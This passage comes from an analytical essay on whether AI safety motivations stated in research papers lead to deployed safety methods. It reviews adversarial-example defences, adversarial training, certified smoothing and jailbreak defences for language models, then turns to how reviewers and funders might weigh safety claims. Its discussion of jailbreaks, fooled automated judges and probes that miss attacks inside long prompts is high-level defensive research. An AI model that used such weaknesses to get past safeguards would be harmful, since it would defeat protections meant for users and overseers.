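| Convey goals that nobody can write as a formula (Christiano and colleagues) | Largely, for goals people can judge by looking |
| Make language models helpful, honest and harmless (Ouyang and colleagues) | Partly: far more helpful, fewer inventions, uneven results on harm |
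| Prevent mistakes that become subtler as AI grows more powerful (Stiennon and colleagues) | Mostly not, because people miss subtle mistakes when they compare answers |

The method works best for the purposes that also improve a product, as one would expect if developers adopted it mainly because customers liked the results. In that case, they would probably have deployed it even if it had done nothing for safety. Deployment is stronger evidence of a safety benefit for a method such as a probe that detects requests for cyberattacks. Such a probe attracts few customers, so a developer that runs one presumably believes that it reduces misuse, though the developer may be wrong.

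Medicine has the same gap between use and benefit, which is why Waters and Prasad counted the cancer therapies that helped patients live longer separately from those that came into use. A follow-up study of safety motivations would need a similar second measure in addition to the five steps. For each deployed method, the tracers would look for a comparison of the same model with and without it on the harm the paper named. InstructGPT would pass on invented facts but fail on social bias. For subtle mistakes, the comparison would need people or tools that can find errors the original evaluators missed.

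## Adversarial robustness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread quickly because customers liked the results. Defences against adversarial examples are harder to sell because they usually make a model slightly worse at its main task, and the attackers they guard against have been hard to find. Researchers have still written a huge number of papers about these defences, many of which cite security as the motivation.

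An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Interest in them grew after researchers showed in 2013 that altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice could change the label an image classifier gave it.

### The small-distance rule

Most papers on defences assume that an attacker starts with an ordinary input and can change it only a little. To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers *x*, one for the brightness of each colour at each point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a list of changes δ, subject to

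‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This means that no single number may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, researchers usually set ε to 8/255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 points with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, and image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ε of 8/255 lets the attacker change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

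Changes this small can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 input numbers by a weight and sums the results, as a simple probe does. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and each input changes by 8/255 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 = 4.8, which is enough to take the classifier's probability from 8% to 92%.

### Checking the security stories

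Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether the small-distance rule describes any real attacker. They found well over fifty recent papers that followed it. Many made only a passing mention of security, such as calling small changes a "major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs" (deep neural networks). Some named a specific threat, but they almost never discussed it at length. Gilmer and colleagues took five of these threats and considered what somebody with that goal would actually do:

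| Threat named in the literature | Why the attacker would probably do something else |
|---|---|
| A subtly altered stop sign makes self-driving cars crash | Knocking the sign over is easier and always works |
| Malware slips past a detector | Its author can rewrite the program freely, provided it still runs |
| Special glasses fool face recognition at a checkpoint | A good disguise would fool the guard as well |
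| A traffic camera misreads a number plate | People can review the photograph, so the plate has to be unreadable to them too |
| A bank machine reads too large a sum on a cheque | The bank reverses the payment once a teller looks at the image |

Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find any product where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could see. The real attackers they found, such as spammers who put advertisements into images and people who stream boxing matches illegally, can alter a picture as much as they like if the advertisement stays legible or the match stays watchable. They also tested the leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. Other researchers had tried many times to break this defence using only small changes to the image, and had failed. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed any change to the background, the defence failed every time.

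"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" calls its scenarios sketches, and someone who knew more about banks or traffic cameras might find a realistic attack that it missed. Its account of where the small-change rule came from is harder to dispute, because Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce the rule. He and his earlier co-authors intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Much of the security motivation came later, from people who adopted the score. Goodfellow added a note that basic research on small changes might still help security eventually.

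### What security teams reported

Researchers usually build adversarial examples with gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would affect the model's answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether criminals do the same in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). Four of the six authors worked in industry: two at Norton, one at Meta and one at the security company Robust Intelligence.

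"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports that no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, had been traced to adversarial examples. The paper also uses data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used simple tricks that have been around for decades.

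The phishing sample, though, contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it excludes any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove attackers never compute gradients.

Their other industry examples suggest why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them, often without learning why an attempt failed. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed the fewest attempts, 320, but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team needed 608 attempts and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal paid by results might well prefer the faster approach.

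Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and found 88 on attacking or defending machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time. Most of them (78) looked only at deep learning, although real detectors often combine it with simpler methods.

*Ares* (2022) cites an industry survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but had no tools to deal with them, and quotes the remark "This looks futuristic". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that academics carried out some of them with no malicious purpose. Those cases show that an attack is possible, but they aren't evidence that anyone wants to use it maliciously.

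*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the six most studied types of attack with the answers of 271 practitioners, and finds that all six could apply to systems in use. However, it argues that researchers often assume the attacker has information that outsiders seldom get. Together with the earlier criticism, this means that many papers gave attackers too much knowledge of the model and too little freedom to change the input.

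### Why so many defences failed

A defence's main score is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack. Measuring it exactly would require finding the most harmful allowed change to every input, which is generally far too hard to compute. Researchers search for a harmful change instead, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

Researchers test a defence by searching for changes to pictures that make the model misclassify them, so a weak search can only make the defence look better than it is. If the search succeeds on 20 of 100 pictures, they report a robust accuracy of 80%. If a better search later succeeds on 90, the true figure is at most 10%. Some defences did little except make the usual search harder. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that three later papers showed to be weaker than reported.

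One warning sign is a defence that appears to do better against an attacker who knows more about the model. This result can't be right, since the better-informed attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out how to test defences properly. Its checklist includes using adaptive attacks (those designed for the particular defence), trying a variety of methods, and checking that each search has run for long enough. A year later, other researchers released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. This made defences much easier to compare, although a fixed set of attacks can't replace adaptive ones.

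### Adversarial training

The best-known defence trains a model on attacked inputs. Training normally adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce its error *L* on examples *x* with correct labels *y*. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Adversarial training searches for the allowed change to each picture that hurts the model most, then adjusts the weights to cope with it. The search usually takes ten steps per picture. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), this makes each round of training require about nine times as much computation.

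Progress was steady but slow. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, one model from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 59.5% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The best result had risen to 71% by 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74%. The record on RobustBench is 75.3%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the record is 62.1%, even though the limit is half as large.

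Bartoldson and colleagues predict that larger models and more data would eventually raise accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to about 90% at most. Part of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the test. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer matched their labels. Unless somebody finds a better method, reaching human accuracy would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

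A defended model also makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it. The record holder on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose the undefended model fails on every attacked picture and attacked pictures make up a share *q* of the total. The two models do equally well when

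5.9 × (1 − *q*) = 75.3 × *q*

which gives *q* = 7.3%. With the ImageNet figures the threshold is about 16%. One successful attack may do far more damage than an ordinary mistake, which would lower both thresholds. But a company that has never knowingly met such an attacker has little reason to accept the extra errors, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that security practitioners have not made these defences a priority.

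Adversarial training for image classifiers has clearly reached the third step of follow-up, comparison with alternatives, but the industry evidence suggests that few companies went further. Some research has since moved closer to real products. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies a detector in use and discusses attackers who guess instead of computing gradients.

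### Certified smoothing

Because so many defences failed under better attacks, some researchers looked for guarantees that hold against any attack within the limit. The most widely used method is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gets that answer, and *p* is more than half, no change smaller than

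*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 90%, *R* is 0.32. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 for each number, compared with the 8 that the usual rule allows. More noise can increase the guaranteed distance, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify.

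*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for early versions of randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as the sum of all the changes to a picture. For a total change of 1.0, equivalent to changing one colour value from 0 to 255, a 2019 method could guarantee correct answers on 33% of pictures and a 2020 method on 59%. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) chose the amount of noise separately for each picture. They achieved a relative improvement of 16% to 20% over earlier methods of that type at medium distances, using 60% more computation. They measured distance differently, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2019 and 2020 figures.

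The amount of compute smoothing needs is a serious obstacle. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts it at thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model for each picture, and notes that the guarantee still has a small chance of being wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* makes smoothing almost ten times faster, but it still takes a lot of compute. Smoothing was also designed for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes, so it doesn't transfer easily to models that write text.

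The guarantee is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only whether the label will change, not whether it is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the model labels it a dog, smoothing may certify the wrong label. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) worry that the word "certified" will lead users to drop other precautions. They think significant problems remain before these methods can be meaningfully deployed. Smoothing has therefore reached the third step too, but by their assessment it is still some way from the fifth.

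### What changed with language models

People do try to get around chatbots' safeguards, so researchers no longer have to imagine attackers. But they can no longer define an attack as a small change to an input. A jailbreak can be any text, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this makes the problem harder to define, solve and measure.

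The hardest part of adversarial training to apply to language models is the search for attacks. A program can't change a word by a tiny amount the way it can change a pixel's brightness, and people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Developers therefore train mainly on attacks they already know about. Measuring the result is also harder, because researchers often ask another language model whether an answer is harmful, and that model can be wrong or be fooled. Companies also update their systems without announcing it, so two groups testing the same product may be testing different versions.

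Several ideas from the older literature carried over to language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training against attacks "a standard but flawed defense". Separate classifiers that detect attacks are also in use, including the ones that read activations in Gemini. Some research on language models uses random changes to the input, which resemble smoothing but come without a guarantee. Rando and colleagues stress that nobody can calculate how much security any of these methods provides.

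Researchers disagree about whether the defences are improving. The Singapore document reports that developers' efforts have made safeguards significantly harder to get past. It also cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 deployed AI systems. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Both positions can be true, and which one matters depends on the harm. Making attacks harder helps against spammers, who will look for something easier. It is much less reassuring if a single successful attack could help someone build a biological weapon.

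Some researchers view the change more favourably. They regard the small-distance rule as a simplification that served its purpose, and think the field looks less successful now only because it has taken on real security problems. Rando and colleagues reply that if researchers couldn't solve the simple version in a decade, they are unlikely to solve a vaguer, harder one without more rigour.

### Testing against opponents who adapt

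The strongest argument for the robustness literature is that it changed how people test safeguards. After so many defences had failed, showing that a new one stopped the old attacks was no longer enough. The 2019 checklist and AutoAttack are still in use, even in neighbouring fields. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses both to study how models leak their training data.

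Work on deployed safeguards shows the same habit. Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers, and Google DeepMind's researchers warned that their probes would do little against attackers who adapt. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the robustness literature. Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows how a system works, and security staff would probably have brought that assumption to AI companies anyway. Nicholas Carlini provides at least a personal link, since he was first author of the 2019 checklist, co-wrote the paper with Rando, and now works at Anthropic.

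A list of deployed methods would miss most of this benefit, because a system card is unlikely to mention a safeguard that a developer dropped after it failed such a test. The small-distance rule helped here because it was artificial, which made it exact enough for other researchers to show that a defence had failed. Showing this is much harder with a vague promise to prevent harmful answers.

Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should state whether they aim to fix a real security problem or to improve scientific understanding, and that readers should judge them accordingly. Many of the papers on small changes to images would have had a stronger case if they had said their aim was scientific understanding.

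## How reviewers and funders should weigh stated safety benefits

Conference reviewers, who judge finished papers, and funders, who usually have only a plan to go on, may both have to decide how much credit to give a claim that the work will make AI safer. The answer depends mainly on how much more often such claims appear in papers that lead to safety methods than in papers that don't.

### A calculation with invented numbers

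Nobody has measured those rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers, and other people later use 50 of them (5%) in a safety method. A stock sentence about safety appears in 90% of those 50 papers and in 70% of the other 950. A tested use, the strongest kind of safety motivation, appears in 60% of the 50 and 10% of the 950.

| What the paper contains | Papers later used | Papers not used | Chance of use |
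|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence | 45 | 665 | 6.3% |
| No stock sentence | 5 | 285 | 1.7% |
| Tested use | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| No tested use | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

When a paper has a stock sentence about safety benefits, a reviewer should raise the estimated chance that it leads to safety work from 5% to about 6%, which will rarely change a decision. If the paper tests the safety use it describes, the estimate should rise to 24%, though most such papers still don't lead to safety work.

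Both results follow from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before × (share of used papers with the statement / share of unused papers with it)

The stock sentence appears in 90% of successful papers and 70% of the rest, a ratio of about 1.3. The ratio for the tested use is 6, because it appears in 60% of successful papers and 10% of the rest. The stock sentence is therefore weaker evidence of success, even though more successful papers contain it.

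The chance a reviewer would give a paper before reading it matters just as much. If 20% of papers in one line of work led to use, a paper from that line with only the stock sentence would have a 24% chance, the same as a paper with a tested use in the original example. A funder may therefore learn more from what happened to similar earlier projects than from anything in the application.

Penalising papers without the stock sentence would stop working as soon as authors noticed, though the table seems to support it, since only 1.7% of those papers lead to use. All 1,000 papers would then include the sentence, and a reviewer who read it could only assume the overall 5% chance of use. A tested use takes more effort to imitate, but it can still be imitated. If reviewers rewarded tests and 30% of the unused papers came to include a token one, the chance that a paper with a test leads to use would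 fall from 24% to 9.5%.

These figures don't measure how much good a method would do or whether someone would have built it anyway. A funder could sensibly pay for a 6% chance of something very valuable. But the case for that grant would depend on the size of the benefit, and a stock sentence about safety isn't evidence of that either.

### Promises in grant applications

Researchers in other fields have promised benefits to funders for much longer. Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, interviewed 50 academics in Britain and Australia about the sections of grant applications that describe a project's expected benefits to society. Some admitted embellishing theirs, a practice Chubb and Watermeyer call "impact sensationalism".

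Academics have little reason to confess to embellishing if they haven't done it, so the practice clearly exists, though fifty interviews can't show how common it is. The temptation is probably stronger in a grant application than in a conference paper, because funding depends on the application and there are no results yet to compare with what it promises.

UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, stopped requiring a separate "Pathways to Impact" plan in March 2020, but still wanted applicants to consider impact in the main case for their research. NeurIPS dropped its compulsory impact statement after one year.

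Since 1997, the US National Science Foundation has asked reviewers to consider a project's "broader impacts" as well as its scientific merit. Grant holders report on their projects afterwards, which makes it possible to compare what they promised with what they did. A weakness of this evidence is that the people who made the promises also write the reports.

Even if researchers usually delivered the broader impacts they promised, that would be weak evidence that stated safety motivations lead to safety work. Many broader impacts are activities that researchers control, such as training students or running a workshop for schools. But if a researcher promises that a finding will help developers detect deception, developers who haven't committed to anything would have to do much of the work.

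### Judging interpretability by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues want reviewers to judge interpretability research by its "actionability", meaning how much its findings help people make decisions outside interpretability. Their proposal centers on the two scales described earlier, concreteness and validation.

Orgad and colleagues blame the current shortage of interpretability papers with practical demonstrations largely on incentives. Conferences accept interpretability papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Researchers who build ordinary models have to beat earlier scores on a shared benchmark, but interpretability has few agreed benchmarks. Its researchers often compare a new method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve".

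One proposed remedy is to compare each method with the simplest alternative available to a developer. A researcher who uses interpretability to make a model refuse harmful requests should check whether a well-written instruction or a little extra training works just as well, and whether the method carries over to other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact. A method meant to help people make decisions has to be tested with people, because earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably improve their performance.

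*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion to the paper, turns this into advice for authors. It recommends starting from a problem, such as finding out why a model invents answers to medical questions and using the explanation to reduce the errors. It also recommends identifying who could act on the result. A developer may need to know which training examples caused a fault, while a regulator needs a summary of the whole system.

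The best figure on how often papers fall short comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. One flag was enough, so a paper's other reviewers may have disagreed. If each paper had three reviewers, and each independently flagged 8% of the papers they read, about 22% of papers would get at least one flag. But people who submit to such a workshop have presumably tried to make their work actionable, so reviewers might flag a much larger share of interpretability papers in general.

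In their proposal, Orgad and colleagues deliberately count improvements in performance as well as safety, so the Mamba designers' use of research on induction heads is a success by their standard. A funder who wants safer models would also need to require that the research be used for a safety purpose.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online post, makes a more general objection. Methods that use a model's internals take extra work, but reviewers compare them with methods that avoid that work. The post argues that only research that improves a score will survive, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works, and that eventually nobody will treat understanding as a separate goal.

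The comparison carries a real risk if it is the only test a paper has to pass, but that is a weak reason to avoid it. Such comparisons helped persuade Google DeepMind to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still finds it unclear how much unique practical value mechanistic interpretability offers, and makes answering that question the main goal of safety-focused work in the area.

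### Curiosity and use-inspired research

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) is the best-known reply to the pragmatic approach. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, wrote it in response to Nanda's announcement that his team would concentrate on measurable safety problems. Bau argues from the history of glassmaking on the Venetian island of Murano.

Bau thinks AI offers an opportunity to study thinking itself, much as the telescope let Galileo study the sky, and that researchers should take it even without a practical reason. In 1600 Murano's craftsmen were making spectacles, a very useful product that Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass, and in 1609 Galileo ground lenses of Murano glass to build a stronger one. The Venetian senate doubled his salary because the instrument made distant ships visible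 hours earlier. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

Galileo's success alone can't show how often curiosity leads to discoveries, since we have mostly forgotten the people who looked at something interesting and learned nothing. The details of his case also slightly favour the other side. The senate paid him for spotting ships, so practical use helped support his astronomy. A reader pointed out that Galileo wasn't an idle observer, because he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added some of that context.

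The disagreement with Orgad and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they accept that exploratory work is necessary and that not every paper has to be immediately useful. Bau also gives reviewers a good reason to stop expecting safety motivations. If a paper explains something important about how models represent meaning, a reviewer can accept it for that. Saying that the finding may one day prevent a catastrophe adds nothing to the science, and without such claims readers would have fewer empty promises to sort through.

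Other researchers look for a middle course in the work of Donald Stokes, who classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a use in mind. He used Niels Bohr as the example of seeking understanding alone and Louis Pasteur as the example of doing both. Pasteur helped establish the germ theory of disease while solving practical problems such as keeping drinks from spoiling. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* (2026) recommends Pasteur's approach, in which researchers choose a practical problem and then try to understand it deeply, hoping to find solutions that generalise and have known limits.

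The simple probes averaged over the text, which worked on short requests but missed attacks inside long prompts. Someone who understood why averaging worked on short requests could have predicted this failure. A reviewer could therefore ask authors who claim a safety benefit where they expect their method to stop working. Their answer is easier to check than a statement that the method is promising.

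*Toward safety case inspired basic research* makes a similar proposal for AI safety in general. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If researchers started from a gap in such an argument, they would know from the beginning who needed their result.

But researchers can easily label their work "use-inspired," and even work that deserves the label shouldn't get all the funding. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), which traces Stokes's influence on American science policy, quotes an NSF official who resisted pressure in 2014 to move all basic research into Pasteur's category. He attributed the temptation to a human liking for quick results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open how to divide funding between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, and adds that the question doesn't appear to be technical. *Assessing skeptical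 views of interpretability research* recommends judging the field claim by claim instead of dismissing whole areas, which is also the most practical advice for a reviewer assessing a single paper.

### Risk sheets

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, 2022) proposes a standard form for explaining a paper's safety claims. Researchers state how the paper is meant to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and which hazards it affects. They also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a large loss of life.

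Other questions cover weaknesses. Authors tick a box if their findings rest on strong assumptions or haven't been demonstrated on leading models. They tick another if the method depends heavily on human reliability or would make a system much less capable or profitable. They also have to explain how the work might speed up dangerous capabilities, and why it helps safety more than general capabilities.

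The sheet is clearly better than a stock sentence about safety benefits. It treats helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, so the InstructGPT researchers would have had to acknowledge that their method advanced both. Filling in a sheet for a defence against small changes to images might have prompted researchers to describe an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found that papers on such defences seldom did this at length.

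Filling in the sheet takes perhaps an hour or two for each paper, but authors are still assessing themselves. They can describe a frightening scenario and leave the awkward boxes blank, and a reviewer may not know enough to object. They can also complete the sheet without naming anyone who would use their result. Because the sheet covers only existential risk, it suits a paper on deceptive models much better than one on privacy or medical errors. A funder could fix some of these problems by asking for the evidence behind each answer and checking a few sheets at random.

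### How well people and models judge safety proposals

All these proposals assume that reviewers can recognise promising safety research given enough information. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how much experienced researchers agree on which safety research is promising, and whether language models can predict their opinions.

The study started from 93 research proposals written by people for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The study team used a Claude model to work out what questions might have led to those proposals, added some questions of their own, and had the model write 135 new proposals in response. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. They scored alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

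Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, two researchers who compared the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They agreed clearly, 68% of the time, only after a discussion and only when the first researcher reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the text.

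The final benchmark contains the 92 pairs where one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Another researcher would agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate often relies on combined scores from two people, because no other researcher had read both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had read both, agreement was 83%.

The language models did much worse, scoring from about 41% to 60%. Only the best, Claude Fable 5, scored narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

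The comparison between people and models isn't quite fair because, as a reader of *TASTE* objected, the people had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. One of the researchers replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but did much worse on the other 18, apparently because models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question.

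For funders, a more important limitation is that the labels are opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so even when researchers agreed, as they did 77% of the time, they may have chosen the wrong proposal. The study also compared safety proposals only with one another, so it didn't test whether people can tell a real safety purpose from one added for show.

The most useful result for a funder is the 53% figure. If one reviewer reads a proposal alone for a few minutes, a second reviewer may well rank it differently, so a grant decided that way depends partly on chance. Having reviewers discuss their scores should remove some errors, but it takes more of their time. A funder could also ask reviewers how confident they are and reconsider the proposals where none of them is sure.

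Having a language model weigh stated safety benefits could make things worse, because the model's standards depend on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models judge machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and compared their judgments with those of experts who had read only the proposals. One older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, approved almost everything. It recognised every proposal the experts considered sound, but only 5.4% of those they considered weak. With more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones.

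People may be no easier to judge than proposals. One senior researcher reviewed his ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. He had originally rated one of the two strongest as "somewhat above average" and the other as "below average".

### What safety funders ask for and publish

Some safety funders partly avoid having to judge applicants' stated safety benefits by choosing the research problems themselves. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, publishes descriptions of problems it wants people to work on and explains why each one matters. One is to build benchmarks that measure how well reward models judge tasks with no single verifiable answer, such as giving research advice. The stated reason is that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on such work. Applicants don't have to invent a safety purpose, so their proposals can focus on whether their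 plan would solve the problem.

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, took a similar approach in a call for research on tests of AI capabilities. It described the challenges it wanted to address and invited short expressions of interest from academics, nonprofits and companies. It expected to give each project $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years.

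If a funder lists the problems it wants solved before anyone applies, it is easier to check the results against that purpose later. An applicant can still relabel existing work to fit a listed problem, and the funder may have chosen the wrong problem.

Little has been published about what these grants achieved. One of the people who run MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, reports that Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's effects in detail several times but has never published the results. A funder may have good reasons for not publishing, since an honest assessment can embarrass grantees, but other funders then can't learn from the assessment or check it for mistakes.

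More information is available about programmes that train people for careers in AI safety, which have received at least $70 million in total. By 2026, none of 17 such programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one published its full cost per outcome.

In a survey by MATS, one of the more open training programmes, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak answer, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. People that committed might well have found another way into the field. Training programmes differ from research grants, but funders of both need to know what would have happened without their money. Participants' own accounts are poor evidence of that.

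### What each policy would cost and how authors could game it

The easiest policy is for reviewers to ignore safety claims without evidence and judge the paper on its other merits. With the invented numbers above, they would lose very little, because the stock sentence changes the chance of use by only about one percentage point. Authors would probably respond by adding a citation or a small experiment to make a claim look supported. The policy could also hurt early research based on a sound idea that can't be tested yet, so reviewers should still consider a step-by-step argument for how the result would help.

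A conference or funder could go further and require anyone who wants credit for a safety benefit to name a user and provide a test. Researchers who propose an alarm for false answers would have to identify who would run it, such as the team that monitors a developer's chatbot, and compare the alarm with a second model that simply reads the text. The main drawback is unequal access. Many of the most important models are closed to outsiders, and a university group may lack both the computing power and the contacts, while a company can name itself as the user. In medicine, papers with industry involvement led to use more often, so knowing the intended user is probably of some value, but rewarding researchers for naming one could direct more credit to large companies.

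Authors could get around the requirement by choosing a weak comparison. Autoencoders would have looked much better if Kantamneni and colleagues had not strengthened the ordinary probes. Authors can also easily get a supportive letter from a company if it commits the company to nothing. Reviewers can reduce both problems by choosing the comparison themselves and asking what result would persuade the named user to adopt the method.

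This policy works best for research that is already close to a safety method. It would have been unreasonable to demand a named user from Alain and Bengio when they introduced probes in 2016. For early work like theirs, it makes more sense to base the first grant or publication on the quality of the finding, then use a second grant to pay someone to try it on a safety problem.

Suppose each follow-up costs $200,000, another invented figure. At the 5% chance in the example, a funder that followed up papers at random would spend an average of $4 million for each paper that led to use, compared with about $830,000 if it chose only papers with a tested use. A sensible funder would pay for cheap early tests first and save the expensive trials for results that passed them. Many attempts would still fail, but publishing the failures can save other people time, as the negative results on autoencoders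 did.

Funding follow-up tests separately gives researchers a reason to leave an obvious test out of the first paper so that they can get a second grant for it. It also tempts them to report that their own idea passed. Funders could open the second grant to other groups, pay the same for a negative result, and refuse to fund a test that should have been in the original paper.

Later audits are the only one of these policies that would supply real numbers for the calculation. A funder would choose a random sample of old grants, perhaps five years after they ended, and pay someone independent to trace each result through the steps of follow-up. If a $10 million programme made 50 grants, auditing 20 of them at 40 hours each and $100 an hour would cost $80,000, or only 0.8% of the budget. These figures are also invented, and an audit that needed confidential information from developers would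 cost more.

Audits should include rejected applicants, because otherwise the funder learns what happened after its grants but not whether the grants made a difference. Suppose a funder scores applications out of 100 and accepts those with at least 70. Applicants who scored 69 are probably very similar to those who scored 70, so if the funded group later achieves much more, that is evidence that the money helped. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs many applicants near the threshold, and most safety programmes are small, so several funders would have to combine their records. They would also need applicants' consent, or another lawful basis, to use the data.

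Authors who expected an audit could promise less, which would often be an improvement, or make promises too vague to break. They could also ask friends to cite the work or try it once. An auditor who counted only citations would miss these favors, but one who asked whether a developer still used the method would probably notice them. The funder should define success before making the grants, because almost any result can be described as progress afterwards.

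Funders could start audits with the applications they already hold from 2020 and 2021, including the ones they rejected, rather than wait for new grants to produce results. Delay is the strongest objection to audits. Some people in AI safety expect systems that surpass humans within a few years, so a finding in 2031 about grants made in 2026 may come too late to help them. The people who run MATS have a related objection to random admission, because it would turn away some of their best applicants while time is short.
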